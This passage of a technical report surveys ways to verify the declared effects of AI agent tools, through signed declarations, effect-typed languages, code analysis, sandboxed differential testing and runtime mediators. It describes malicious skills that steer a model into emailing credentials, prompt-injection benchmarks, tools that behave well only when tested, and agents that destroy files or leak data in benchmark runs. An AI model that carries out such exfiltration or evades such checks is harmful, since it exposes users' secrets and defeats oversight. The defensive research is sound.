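Zhu and Wang wrote 40 test cases, 32 of them unsafe, and ClosureBound decided all 40 correctly. A check of only the main Skill's identity allowed 26 of the unsafe cases. A check of every dependency, but only at loading time, allowed 20. Zhu and Wang caution that these counts aren't detection rates, since the failures follow directly from what each weaker check leaves out.

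They surveyed 549 public Skills in repositories run by Anthropic and OpenAI. Of the 526 that came with additional files, only 21 named every one of those files in the main document. Sixty-seven Skills linked to files outside their own folders. Someone who reviewed only the main document could easily approve less than the agent would use.

Version binding would help with `lookup_customer` if a developer had added the marketing call after the tool was approved. The company controls the server, so it could include the exact build in the fingerprint. The next build would then need a new approval, and the approver would at least know that the code had changed. An outside server's program can change while its address stays the same, so ClosureBound requires separate evidence of which version is running. If the marketing call was there from the beginning, version binding would not help, because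 the approved build would already be misdeclared.

### A correctly signed mistake

A signature on the declaration of `lookup_customer` proves which colleague made it and that nobody has altered it since. Whether the declaration is true depends on the review before signing. A reviewer who compared the tool's name, description and annotations would find that they agree, because all three describe a lookup. To find the marketing call, the reviewer would have to examine the code and the server's settings, or ask someone who knew about the integration.

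Even careful reviewers may disagree. The human reviewer of Waghmare and Sufi's registry disagreed with about half of the drafted classes in a deliberately difficult sample. A second reviewer's signature would add little if both reviewers relied on the same description.

Control over sources can still be worthwhile even if it misses some mistakes. It keeps out forged declarations and unapproved tools, and it makes some changes trigger another review. It also gives each declaration an owner. Once someone discovers the marketing call, the company knows whom to ask, can correct one reference copy instead of searching through every agent's settings, and can recheck the other tools that the same colleague approved. This doesn't recover the details already disclosed, but it can shorten the time the mistake continues.

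The reply is weaker for a trusted colleague's tool than for a stranger's, because a company that trusts the colleague has a reason to review the declaration less carefully.

### What caution costs

Cautious defaults turn some unknown harms into visible delays, which can be substantial. Based on Trofimov and Novikov's census, a runtime requiring approval for every tool not declared read-only could interrupt the user for up to 74% of the tools from publishers other than the largest. Tool authors could avoid these interruptions by declaring their tools read-only, so a strict default also rewards careless declarations unless somebody checks them.

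Liu tested strict permissions on 24 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents against planted instructions. The agents could read freely but could write only with the values in the benchmark's own solutions. HCP and the comparison gateway blocked every call aimed at an attacker's goal, while unprotected runs of one model, DeepSeek, reached four such goals. But the two controllers also denied 40 other calls in 26 sessions, mostly because a date, title or channel name differed from the benchmark's solution. In 13 sessions, the guarded agent failed a task that the unprotected agent had completed.

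Looser matching wouldn't have solved this. Liu replayed the recorded calls while ignoring differences in format and capitalization, and none of the 241 denials changed. The replay also showed that 97% of the denied writes differed from the approved ones in substance.

A refusal is less disruptive if the runtime offers another way to finish the task. APPA does this by suggesting remedies, such as obtaining approval for one exact call or reading untrusted data in a separate session. With these remedies, an agent using GPT-5.6 Luna completed 88% of a set of office tasks. When Kravchenko and colleagues removed the suggested remedies, it completed 35%. No attack succeeded in either case, so the additional refusals did not measurably improve safety.

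A cautious default would help with `lookup_customer` only if the company treated an unreviewed declaration as unknown, even when its author had filled in every field. Until someone had reviewed the code, a person would have to approve every call to the tool, and those make up 20% of the agent's calls.

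## The case for computing effects from code

A build system can work out a tool's possible effects from its code, without asking the author. To change anything outside its own memory, a program has to call an operation that writes a file, starts a process or sends a network request. A compiler can find these effects by following every call from the tool's main function down to those operations. The author of `lookup_customer` forgot about the marketing integration, but the compiler would still find the code that posts to the marketing service.

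For a function *f* that may call functions *g*₁ to *g*ₖ, the rule is

effects(*f*) = direct(*f*) ∪ effects(*g*₁) ∪ … ∪ effects(*g*ₖ),

where direct(*f*) is the set of outside operations that *f* performs itself. The rule counts both branches of every "if", so it may list effects that never happen. If the compiler knows the true effect of each basic operation and misses no calls, the result satisfies the soundness condition, and a runtime can use it as Req(*a*).

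### Effect types

An ordinary function type describes what goes in and what comes out. An effect type also lists what the function may do in between. In the notation of ETAS, the agent language designed by Tan and colleagues, the lookup tool might begin like this:

`tool lookup_customer(id: string) → Record ![Crm.read]`

The list that the author writes after the exclamation mark is an upper bound on the tool's effects. The compiler computes the effects of the tool's body and rejects the program if the list omits one. Here the body also performs an operation that we could name `Marketing.post`, so the tool won't compile until the author removes the call or adds `Marketing.post` to the list.

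In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) do something similar in Scala 3. Code needs a capability, such as a file handle, to have an effect, and a function's type lists the capabilities it uses. A function that writes text to a file `f` has the type `String ->{f} Unit`, while a function with no capabilities can't write anywhere. They apply this to code that agents write. Secret documents arrive in a wrapper that accepts only functions without capabilities, so an agent can compute with a secret, but the compiler rejects code that would save it to a file. The compiler runs inside an MCP server, so existing agents can use it without modification.

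### How L3M computes a tool's review tier

Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026), in *L3M*, built a whole agent runtime around this idea at Amazon. They wrote it in Lean, the language that Agenra's checker also uses, so the same compiler builds the tools and checks proofs about the runtime. A tool reaches the outside world as follows:

1. The author writes the tool using *effect classes*, each of which is an interface to one part of the world. `NetEffects` covers network requests, for instance, and `FsReadEffects` covers reading files. The classes that a tool uses make up its footprint.
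2. Every operation in these classes requires a *token*. A token carries its own limits, such as the folders a tool may write to or the hosts it may contact, and only the module that defines a kind of token can create one.
3. Only a short, named list of modules, the *ring*, may touch the operating system directly. During every build, a linter (a program that inspects code for forbidden patterns) rejects file writes, process starts and environment reads anywhere else, along with attempts to forge a token. It inspects the code after the compiler has resolved all names, so an alias can't hide a call.
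4. When an agent starts, L3M creates tokens for the permissions in its grant. The model sees only the tools whose footprints those tokens cover.
5. When a tool runs, the code behind each effect class checks the token's limits again before it calls the operating system.

L3M then computes how much review the tool needs. Each effect class has an undo ceiling, the strongest claim anyone may make about reversing its effects. From strongest to weakest, the ceilings are read-only, reversible, agent-reversible (the agent can restore its own state, but outsiders may already have seen the change) and irreversible. A tool gets the weakest ceiling among its classes, which normally determines whether its tier is "jail", "tame", "feral" or "wild". But if tokens limit every class in the footprint, the tool is at worst tame, because a human approved its reach in advance by setting those limits.

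| Effect class | What it allows | Can L3M undo it? | Does a token limit it? | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsRead | Read files in the agent's folders | Nothing to undo | Yes | Jail |
| FsWrite | Change files in those folders | Yes | Yes | Tame |
| Net | Contact the hosts that the token names | No | Yes | Tame |
| GitPush | Send code to the repositories that the token names | No | Yes | Tame |
| Shell | Run a command in a sandbox without a network | No | No | Wild |
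| Redshift | Run SQL on a remote database cluster | No | No | Wild |

By default, wild calls go to a reviewer model, and a human decides only if the agent and the reviewer still disagree after a short exchange. A tool's author can make the runtime more cautious by declaring the tool less undoable than its classes allow. L3M refuses to start if any tool is declared more undoable than its classes allow.

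However, "tame" is a misleading word for an external write, because a network request to an approved host runs without review even though nobody can undo it.

The undo ceilings are also declarations, and a wrong one would affect every tool that uses the class. However, L3M has only about 25 principal classes, few enough to examine closely. Eisenach and colleagues also require evidence for the stronger claims. A reversible ceiling requires a proof that undoing an operation restores the earlier state, while a read-only ceiling needs only a named check and a stated assumption. A class missing from the registry counts as irreversible and unlimited.

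### What L3M proves and what it costs

Eisenach and colleagues prove properties of individual checks in the code that runs. For example, they prove that startup creates no token that the grant doesn't confer, and that under the default settings, a tool always goes to review if its effects can't be undone and aren't limited by a token. They also prove that L3M can restore an edited file, explicitly assuming that Git's storage returns the bytes it was given.

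They rely on the build checks, rather than a proof, to ensure that tokens can't be forged. They don't prove that code outside the ring is pure, and they have no theorem about a whole session. They argue informally that the separate checks fit together.

Their experiments measure how much work an agent can still do. They gave Claude Opus 5 three attempts at each of 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, and counted a task as solved if any attempt passed.

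| Set-up | Tasks solved | Tokens per successful attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with permission checks off | 59.5% | 4.43 million |
| L3M with a shell, no review | 41.7% | 7.70 million |
| L3M with a shell, reviewed; unresolved calls rejected | 43.2% | 12.81 million |
| L3M with tame tools only | 27.0% | 7.74 million |

Without the shell, L3M solved about a third fewer tasks, and its successful attempts fell by nearly half, from 34 to 18. Review added about 85% more model calls but didn't measurably change the success rate. The gap between L3M and Claude Code is harder to interpret because Eisenach and colleagues hadn't tuned L3M's prompts or tool descriptions.

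### Requests and execution in ETAS

L3M's tiers describe one tool at a time, but some rules concern the order of events, such as "ask for approval before changing the repository". Tan and colleagues designed ETAS to check such rules by separating a request for an effect from its execution.

In one example, an agent proposes a patch, a human approves it, and the program requests `Repo.apply`. That request can go to the host, the software that changes the files. The programmer can instead install a *handler*, which intercepts the request and supplies a result locally, as in a dry run that leaves the files alone. The compiler keeps two records. One lists the effects that can escape to the host, so an effect is removed from it when a handler intercepts that effect. The other, the request summary, lists every request in order, including those that a handler intercepts.

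The programmer writes the approval rule as `Approval.request >> Repo.apply`. If *g* stands for an approval request and *w* for a write, the permitted sequences are

1 ⊔ *g*; (*g* ⊔ *w*)\*,

which means either nothing at all, or an approval request followed by any mixture of the two. The compiler compares this with every sequence that the program could produce. If all of them comply, the compiler accepts the program, and if none does, it rejects it. If only some comply, it leaves a monitor in the program that stops a forbidden request at run time.

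One approval request satisfies the rule for any number of later writes, even if the human answers "no". An ordinary "if" in the program checks the answer, and the host has to check that the consent covers this particular patch.

The request summary would also help when a company tests against stand-ins that hide a write. If an ETAS handler stood in for the marketing service, the summary would still include `Marketing.post`, and a label computed from the summary would record the disclosure.

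Tan and colleagues prove that a program commits only operations on its list of escaping effects, and that its requests follow the rules. Both results assume that every outside effect passes through the host and that host operations have no unreported effects.

The tests are small. In ten scenarios for the file-reading part of a coding agent, ETAS produced the expected requests and refusals every time. The compiler accepted two valid sample programs and rejected four faulty ones, including one with a forbidden write hidden behind a dry-run handler. An independent model of the monitor agreed with a direct check of the rules in all 419,712 comparisons, which is better evidence that the rules have their intended meaning.

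The main drawback is that developers have to write the agent and its tools in a new language. Tan and colleagues report that their optimizer reduced running time by 23.2% and input tokens by 67.8%, but the baseline was unoptimized ETAS, so these figures don't show what a company would gain or lose by switching.

### Ordinary Python

Few companies will rewrite their tools in Lean or ETAS. *ACaM* (Santra, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) computes effects from existing Python code instead. It traces how data moves through an agent's code and uses a language model only for questions the code's structure can't settle, such as whether a condition is really a permission check. The model's output can't override a fact established by the code analysis. Where the analysis can't resolve something, it reports "UNKNOWN" rather than "safe".

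ACaM also analyzes tools in combination, whereas DCIChecker compares one tool at a time with its description. In one example, `get_news` stores a secret access token in shared memory, and `sync_prefs` posts the contents of that memory to a preferences server. Each tool looks harmless alone, but together they send the token to a server that doesn't need it.

On 24 agents that the researchers had annotated by hand, ACaM scored 98.3% on a measure that combines missed properties with false alarms. In 43 unmodified agents, it found 123 paths to running arbitrary code or exposing credentials, and the researchers confirmed by hand that each path existed. These results are impressive for ordinary code, but the analysis could still miss some properties. Santra and colleagues also assume that an attacker hides behind a false description and doesn't write code specifically to defeat the analysis.

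### `lookup_customer` with and without its source

Suppose the company builds `lookup_customer` from source and computes its effects. The result is {read a customer record, send customer details to the marketing service}. The runtime uses this set as Req(*a*). Because the set includes a disclosure that the agent's permissions, *P*, don't allow, the monitor that previously admitted the call now blocks it. If a developer had added the marketing integration only last week, the latest build would have added the new effect to the set.

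How much this helps depends on how finely the system distinguishes effects. If the tool reaches the customer database over the network, its L3M footprint contains `NetEffects` with or without the marketing call, so only the token's list of hosts can block that call. The request to the marketing service fails if the list names only the database, but if it names both hosts, the tool is tame and discloses customer details without review.

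Computed effects also don't reflect settings the compiler can't see. If an administrator has switched off the marketing integration in production, the code still contains a path to it, so the computed set still includes the disclosure. The company then gets a needless prompt or refusal.

Suppose that another company runs `lookup_customer` as a remote service. Only the calling code is available for analysis, so the computed effect is {send a customer number to the lookup server}. This correctly describes what the calling company's software does but omits the marketing service. L3M would treat the call as tame if a token named the lookup server. The call would violate ETAS's assumption that host operations have no unreported effects, and Santra and colleagues explicitly exclude opaque remote components.

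The server's operator could compute the effects and publish them, but the company would then be back to trusting a declaration by its source.

### What stays in the trusted base

Computing effects from code means trusting the software that computes them instead of every tool's author. For L3M, that software includes Lean's kernel and compiler, six small C files that make system calls, the Linux kernel, and programs such as Git. Odersky and colleagues trust the Scala compiler, their capability library and the software that runs the compiled code. They also let library authors mark a module `@assumeSafe`, which exempts it from the checks and leaves its author responsible for its safety. If someone put the marketing call inside such a module without exposing it as an effect, `lookup_customer` would again look like a plain lookup.

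This is usually worthwhile, because one careful review of a shared component benefits every tool built on it. It is less worthwhile for a company with only a few tools, because the company could read each tool's code instead.

Broad permissions are a more practical problem, because the computed effects of a shell, or of a tool such as `execute_sql`, have to cover every command or query it could run. L3M handles this safely by making both wild. But shell commands made up about a quarter of all tool calls in the reviewed Terminal-Bench runs, so a company that wants fewer reviews has to build narrower tools for the same work.

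### When identical code does different things

A tool's code also can't determine what the tool will do if a language model supplies the important content. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a mail skill in *PACE: Provenance-Aware Capability Enforcement for Tool-Using LLM Agents*. (Their PACE is unrelated to ZayxShawn's test for prompt changes.) The skill's code always calls `send_email(body)`, and written instructions tell the model how to compose the body. The harmless and malicious versions of the skill have the same code and interface, but different instructions. The harmless instructions use a fixed template, while the malicious ones tell the model to copy a password or other credential from its context into the email.

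Li and colleagues ask when evidence gathered before a skill runs can justify no longer checking its calls at some exit point, such as the one that sends email. Let *O*(*c*, *s*) be the distribution of what leaves through that exit in context *c* when the secret is *s*, and let *d* measure the difference between two distributions. Removing the check is acceptable if

*d*(*O*(*c*, *s*₀), *O*(*c*, *s*₁)) ≤ *δ*

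for every context *c* and every pair of secrets *s*₀ and *s*₁. In words, someone who watches the exit learns almost nothing about the secret. An admission rule is sound if this holds at every exit for every skill it covers.

Their theorem has two conditions:

- The evidence leads to the same judgment on two versions of a skill that share code and interface, and one of them is safe to leave unchecked.
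- An attacker can supply a context in which the other version exceeds *δ*.

If both hold and the checks at the other exits are fixed, a sound rule that relies only on that judgment must keep checking both versions. Equal judgments lead to equal decisions, so a rule that stopped checking the harmless version would also stop checking the leaking one and would not be sound.

The theorem doesn't apply to evidence that separates the two versions. Li and colleagues also prove that code evidence can be enough when the code's output doesn't depend on the secret once its inputs are fixed, and the inputs don't depend on the secret either. A library call whose arguments are fixed in the code can meet both conditions. The mail skill fails the second condition because the model writes the message body from a context that contains the secret.

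Both versions of the mail skill send email, and an effect type would still list that correctly. Even with a correct list, the contents of the emails still need to be checked. The code of `lookup_customer` contacts the marketing service regardless of the model's instructions, so the computed effects reveal the problem.

Li and colleagues therefore check each call just before it runs, when its actual arguments are available. Their guarantee doesn't cover external calls that a tool's own code makes, such as the one from `lookup_customer` to the marketing service. A company with both kinds of tool needs the code analysis for the lookup and the argument check for the mail skill.

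## The case for running the tool and comparing what it did

A company can also find out what a tool does by running it where it can do no harm and watching. Unlike DCIChecker's comparison, this needs no source code, and it tests the tool with its actual settings, database triggers and installed packages.

The approach combines two techniques. Sandboxed differential execution runs matched copies of an isolated environment with and without a tool call, and attributes any difference between them to the call. Declaration-versus-observation diffing then compares that difference with the effects the tool declares.

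### The procedure

1. Take a snapshot of an isolated environment that contains the tool's server, database and settings. Fill the database with invented data, and send all outgoing traffic through a gateway that logs each request and answers it from a stand-in.
2. Start several control copies from the snapshot and don't call the tool in them. Whatever changes there is background noise, such as clock updates.
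3. Start further copies from the same snapshot and make the call once in each.
4. In every copy, record changes to files and database rows, new processes, and network requests. Keep recording for a while after the tool returns, because some tools queue their writes.
5. Normalize the records. Drop details that differ between any two runs, such as timestamps, and translate the rest into effect types, such as "read a customer record".
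6. Subtract the effects that also appear in the control copies.
7. Compare what is left with the declaration.

If *T* is the set of effects in the copies with the call, *C* the set in the control copies and *D* the set the tool declares, the last step reports a misdeclaration when

*T* \ *C* ⊈ *D*.

Normalizing too coarsely can hide a write. Suppose a server sends its own usage statistics to a marketing company every minute, and a tool on that server sends customer details to the same company. If normalization records both as "contact the marketing company", that effect also appears in the control copies, and the subtraction removes it. An effect type therefore has to keep at least the destination and the kind of data.

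Intermittent noise causes the opposite mistake. If a server checks for software updates in 10% of runs, a test with one control copy and one call copy has a 9% chance of showing the check only in the call copy. The tester makes this less likely by running many pairs of copies and choosing at random which copy in each pair gets the call. If the call has no influence on an effect and only one copy in a pair shows it, that copy is equally likely to be the call copy or the control. The chance that the effect appears in the call copy in all *k* such pairs is then 1/2ᵏ, which is about 3% for five pairs and 0.1% for ten.

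### `lookup_customer` in a test network

Suppose the company copies its lookup server into such a network, with the marketing integration switched on as in production. Every invented customer has an email address that exists nowhere else, so a request containing one of these addresses must come from the test.

In ten control copies, the server starts, lists its tools and waits. The recorder captures a clock update and a health check. In the ten paired copies, the runtime also calls `lookup_customer` once. Subtracting the control effects leaves reading a customer record, adding a line to the server's log, and sending customer details to the marketing service.

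The log line is undeclared too, but if log lines counted as writes, hardly any tool would be read-only. *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets a small model run read-only calls before a larger model has reviewed them. The paper classes tools partly by observed effect and accepts that even a discarded read may leave traces, such as access logs, on an outside service. The company can also accept such traces by keeping a short list of effects to ignore, provided it writes the list before the test. Otherwise a busy reviewer may add whatever effects the test finds.

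The request to the marketing service isn't on that list, and in all ten pairs it appears only alongside the call. The company can now check each MCP annotation.

| Declared value | Observation that would contradict it | Result for `lookup_customer` |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint`: true | The call changes data in any system | Contradicted, if the marketing service stores what it receives |
| `destructiveHint`: false | The call overwrites or deletes something | Not contradicted |
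| `idempotentHint`: true | A second identical call has a further effect | Contradicted, if a second request creates a second entry |
| `openWorldHint`: false | The call reaches an outside party | Contradicted |

The gateway logs the request itself, so it doesn't matter that the stand-in stores nothing. But the log shows only that the tool sent the details, so the company has to consult the marketing service's documentation or staff to learn what happens to them next.

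The result also depends on the copy matching production. Test servers often lack the access keys for outside services, and the marketing integration might skip the request if its key is missing. The comparison would then find no mismatch. If another company ran `lookup_customer`, the tester couldn't copy its server, and the only outgoing data visible at the gateway would be a customer number.

### Which steps already exist

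The full procedure is this report's synthesis. Published systems implement most of the steps, but none of the systems described below runs control copies without the tool call and subtracts the effects seen in those copies.

*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) comes closest to covering the whole sequence. It vets tools before an agent may use them. It traces a tool's system calls, runs the tool against imitation services, and records the results as facts such as "undeclared network access". Fixed rules then decide whether to reject the tool, restrict it or admit it.

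Ravindran and Deochake tested it on eight harmless tools and eight malicious variants with unchanged descriptions. The table shows how many of these tools the logic-based version of the rules rejected as the evidence grew.

| Evidence | Malicious tools rejected | Harmless tools rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions only | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Plus system-call traces | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Plus observed effects | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
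| Plus source code | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

Running the tools helped mainly by clearing the harmless ones, although ToolGuardian still restricted all eight. Running them caught only one more malicious tool than checking their descriptions had. With 16 tools, one case either way would change the comparison, but the result fits Ravindran and Deochake's own warning that a run may not reach every branch.

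Other systems implement individual steps of this method. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) describes running MCP servers in containers and logging their outgoing web requests with an interceptor. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) describes planting recognizable values in files, settings and tool inputs, then looking for them in the tool's output. These values are similar to the invented email addresses in the example.

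Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *My Credentials, Please*, use matched runs but vary the sandbox instead of the call. They place a fake credential outside the files a tool should need. A crafted request must retrieve the credential without the sandbox but not with it, and an ordinary request must still work inside the sandbox. They reset the environment between runs and confirmed 150 cases on real MCP servers.

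Nearly all of those cases are unauthorized reads. Huang and colleagues didn't measure writes systematically, though in one case study a tool wrote a file outside its storage folder, and the tool's response would not have shown this. They compared behaviour with limits that a language model had drafted, and they haven't measured how accurate those limits are.

No published test seems to run MCP tools and check the four annotations against what the tools do. ToolGuardian uses plain-language descriptions instead. Trofimov and Novikov say measuring the gap between declared and actual behaviour would require analysing the implementations.

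### What the nearest direct test found

Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) came closest in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, using simulated tools from agent benchmarks. They turned the text an agent sees about each tool into a contract that a program can check. The program starts a fresh environment, takes a snapshot, calls the tool, takes a second snapshot, and tests each clause of the contract. Some clauses require that nothing outside the advertised effect changes, so these could catch an undeclared write.

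One tool adds mobile data to a phone line. Its description requires the line to be active, but somebody had commented out the check. When the program called the tool on a suspended line, the tool added 40 gigabytes and created an $80 draft bill.

In AgentDojo, the benchmark that tests agents with planted instructions, at least 5 of the 25 tools that change data diverged from their descriptions. All five did less than described. For example, a tool for inviting someone to Slack never sent the invitation email, and a cancelled calendar event still appeared in searches. The 20% rate therefore covers missing effects in one set of simulated tools, and is little help in estimating how often real tools make undeclared writes.

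The choice of which tools to test matters too. On another benchmark, tau2-bench, Bellibatlu and colleagues tested the tools that the benchmark flags as changing data. Their test would have missed a tool wrongly flagged as read-only, just as a gate that checks only declared writes misses `lookup_customer`. A company that wants to find misdeclared writes has to start with the tools declared read-only.

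### Why a clean comparison proves less

A single undeclared effect violates the soundness condition. Once the tester has ruled out noise and wrong attribution, the declaration is known to be wrong, however many other runs are clean.

A clean comparison shows only that no undeclared effect appeared with the inputs and states tested, on the channels the tester recorded. A tester who records only files and network traffic, for example, will miss a database trigger.

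Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, build this limit into the result. Their system, EffectMatch, compares the lasting changes from an operation with the changes that an application approved. In their example, the application approves marking an invoice as paid, but a database trigger also inserts a notification, and the call still returns success. EffectMatch gives one of three verdicts:

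- **Exact:** the observed changes are complete and equal the approved ones.
- **Diverged:** the observed changes are complete and differ from the approved ones.
- **Indeterminate:** the system can't establish that it has seen every change.

The record counts as complete only if it comes from an environment in which EffectMatch observes or blocks every route to a lasting change. If EffectMatch can't classify a route, it doesn't start the operation. On 12 business tasks, the researchers tested 39 combinations of task and injected fault, three times each. EffectMatch rejected every mismatch and let every clean run through. In a wider comparison on 206 public tasks, it again stopped every incorrect change they tested.

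EffectMatch judges one operation at a time, so even an "exact" verdict applies only to the call it judged. Testing a declaration requires generalizing from the calls tried to all the others, and Bellibatlu and colleagues measured how often such testing misses defects. They planted 51 defects in real benchmark tools, and their program caught 11. It missed 33, and the other seven ended in errors or couldn't be tested. In 29 of the 33 misses, the contract had a clause for the defect, but no test call produced a visible difference. Either the calls never reached the altered code, or the alteration made no difference. They conclude that passing the check doesn't establish that a tool conforms to its contract.

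The alarms were much more reliable. All 25 flags on planted defects were correct. Of five harmless cases designed to look like defects, the program flagged two. In one of them, a call set a passenger's baggage count to the number it already had, and the program reported that the tool ignored its input because the record had not changed. This error arose because snapshots show only net changes. They also miss a record that a tool adds and then deletes before the second snapshot, so a recorder needs to log individual writes as well.

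### How many runs are enough

If a tool makes an undeclared write on a share *p* of runs, independently each time, the chance that *n* runs include at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Setting this to 95% and solving for *n* gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), rounded up.

| Share of runs with the write | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it | Chance of seeing it in 300 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | Almost 100% |
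| 1% | 299 | 95% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 26% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 3% |

This reverses the calculation for clean test runs, but the label now comes from the recorder instead of the declaration. `lookup_customer` writes every time, so one recorded run is enough to detect the write.

The figures hold only if the recorder never misses a write. If it catches half of all writes, a write that happens in 1% of runs is recorded in 0.5% of them, and the tester needs 598 runs instead of 299.

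For a company with 20 tools, running each one 299 times takes 5,980 runs, plus the control copies. Computers can do that overnight for most tools. Preparing a working environment for each tool takes longer and sometimes isn't possible. When Huang and colleagues tried to start 7,222 open-source MCP servers, 86.3% of those in Python and 72.7% of those in Node started, but only 11.9% of those in Rust did.

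Choosing the inputs deliberately can save many runs. Suppose the marketing integration runs only for customers in one of 50 equally common regions. A randomly chosen customer triggers it 2% of the time, so the tester needs 149 runs for a 95% chance of triggering it at least once. Testing one customer from each region is certain to trigger it within 50 runs, but the tester has to think of varying the region.

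### When the write depends on a condition

The calculation is wrong when runs share whatever triggers the write. Suppose a tool sends data out on 1% of days. If the tester makes 299 runs on one afternoon, either all of them send data or none does, so the chance of catching it is 1% instead of 95%. Spreading the runs over 299 days would make them independent, but few companies can wait that long to approve a tool.

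A condition that never holds in the test is worse, because *p* in the formula is the share of *test* runs that include the write. If a setting, a missing key or an empty database prevents the write during testing, *p* is zero and no number of test runs will detect the write, however often it happens in production.

Some effects also need several calls. Huang and colleagues found that a tool called `git_add`, in Anthropic's MCP server for the version-control system Git, accepted files from outside the project folder. The call returned an ordinary confirmation. A second tool, which displays pending changes, then revealed the contents of the file. A test that called each tool once from a fresh snapshot could miss this. (Anthropic's server has since received a fix.)

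A tool written to deceive can exploit any of these gaps. It may behave well whenever its surroundings look like a test, and its author can adapt to the tester's habits. The table of runs doesn't apply to such a tool, because the write isn't a random event with a fixed rate. Making the test look more like production helps, but nobody can quantify how much.

Hu, Goel and Bindschaedler (2026), in *Don't Trust the Code, Check Its Effects*, argue against relying on testing for systems code, such as a disk driver, that a language model writes separately for each machine. Hostile code can hide an effect behind a branch that no test exercises, and rerunning the code can't check an irreversible effect after the fact.

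They would therefore not let the generated code execute commands itself. The driver only proposes each command, and a fixed, trusted component called the mediator carries it out if the specification allows it. Suppose the operating system requests a write to block 100 and the driver proposes a write to block 200. Both are legal addresses, so a general safety check might pass the command. The mediator compares the command with the original request and rejects it because the block numbers differ.

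This position paper has no implementation or measurements. Its most useful contribution here is a list of six conditions that determine whether a mediator can work. Much the same conditions apply to a recorder in a test network, as the last column shows for `lookup_customer`.

| Condition | What the mediator needs | How a test of `lookup_customer` could fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Legibility | To tell from an effect alone which operation it belongs to | The gateway logs encrypted traffic and can't tell an upload from a query |
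| Observable inputs | To see everything that the specification depends on | The log omits which customer the call was about |
| Correlatability | To group effects by operation | Two calls overlap, and their requests mix |
| Completeness | To have every outside effect pass through it | The server has a second network connection |
| Enumerable outcomes | To know every form that a result can take | The stand-in always reports success, so the tool never retries |
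| Explicit durability | To know what will survive a crash | The copy shuts down before the tool's queue empties |

Hu, Goel and Bindschaedler recommend checking effects at the level of abstraction the specification uses. A disk driver's commands name their operations, but a single block written to disk could belong to a new folder or a deleted one, or be a mistake. For MCP tools, a log that records "customer details sent to the marketing service" is therefore far more useful than one that records bytes.

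### Comparing effects while the agent works

Three related systems examine effects while an agent works. All three can inform the comparison, although none of them tests whether a tool's author described the tool correctly.

*Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* deals with approvals that go out of date. For example, if somebody joins a mailing list after a user approves an email to it but before the agent sends it, the email will reach more people than the user agreed to. The paper's system, EffectGuard, does a dry run to work out the call's actual effect, prompts the user to approve that effect, and checks just before execution that the call won't do more than the user approved.

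EffectGuard was tested on 1,377 tool calls that language models had proposed in four simulated domains. In 7.8% of cases, or about 107, approving the call, the session or the arguments let through effects wider than the user had approved. EffectGuard let through none of these effects and blocked no harmless calls. Locking everything to the approved snapshot also let none through, but it blocked some harmless calls.

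The second check also matters for declarations, because a tool's effects may change after it is tested. But EffectGuard does dry runs only for risky actions. If a runtime used `readOnlyHint` to decide which actions are risky, `lookup_customer` would never get a dry run. A dry run that skipped the marketing request would also miss the disclosure.

*Claim Plane* (Nikolaev, 2026) compares coding agents' declared edits with their actual ones. It is designed for agents that work on the same program at once. Before an agent starts, a planner declares which files, and which regions within them, the agent will or may edit. A broker then carries out the agent's edits and stops any outside the declaration. Claim Plane's guarantee doesn't cover edits that bypass the broker.

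In a follow-up study, Nikolaev used 30 pairs of programming tasks with three runs each. Under the rules that let agents expand into regions declared as possible, the broker stopped 46 of the 90 runs for undeclared edits. In 45 of the 46, the declaration included the file but not the edited region. Fifteen of those edits were within ten lines of a declared region.

The planner was a language model predicting work that hadn't happened yet, so 46 in 90 isn't an estimate of how often tool authors are wrong. The count also depends heavily on the unit of comparison. If the broker had compared only file names, it would have stopped one run instead of 46. With the stricter comparison, only 22.2% of the runs completed both tasks successfully, compared with 50.0% when the agents took turns. A company that diffs tool effects must also choose how detailed the comparison should be. "Writes to the customer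 database" may be too coarse to catch a harmful change, while a list of exact fields may raise an alarm at every software update.

*SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) shows that recording effects is practical on a large scale. It tests coding agents on 716 tasks, each in a fresh container with its own files, databases and project history. It records the agent's commands and the resulting changes, and checks them for harm such as destroyed files or leaked data. Even the best of the 13 models had a harmful-violation rate above 54%.

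That figure describes what models choose to do with their tools. If a model deletes the wrong folder with an accurately declared delete command, SABER counts the deletion against the model, but the command would pass a declaration test. Some of SABER's evidence also consists of changes that the task's designer chose in advance to watch. This works for a benchmark, because the designer knows the danger, but a company looking for a forgotten integration doesn't yet know where to look.

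### Checking that the test is isolated

The whole procedure also depends on the declaration that the test environment is isolated. That declaration was false in the Anthropic cybersecurity tests that Tan and colleagues recount. A configuration error had left the internet reachable, so the test itself made an external write.

The same error in the company's test network would send made-up customer records to the real marketing service, which would be a nuisance. If the tool under test paid invoices, the error would result in real payments.

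The company can test isolation much as it tests a tool. Before each batch of runs, a program inside the environment tries to contact an outside server that the company owns. The attempt should fail and appear in the gateway's log. If the message arrives, the batch doesn't start. The program should try every route it can, including direct connections that don't use the gateway's address and any second network interface.

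The recorder needs a check too, because a broken recorder produces clean comparisons. The tester can add a decoy tool that is declared read-only but makes one known write of each kind: a file, a database row, a new process and an outgoing request. If the procedure doesn't report all four, a clean result for `lookup_customer` isn't evidence that the tool is read-only.

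## The case for holding back every external write

The gateway that records a tool's requests during a test could also run when the agent does real work, holding each outgoing request until a check approves it. The runtime would then no longer need to know in advance which tools write. For example, the gateway would hold the request from `lookup_customer` to the marketing service, whatever the tool's author had declared.

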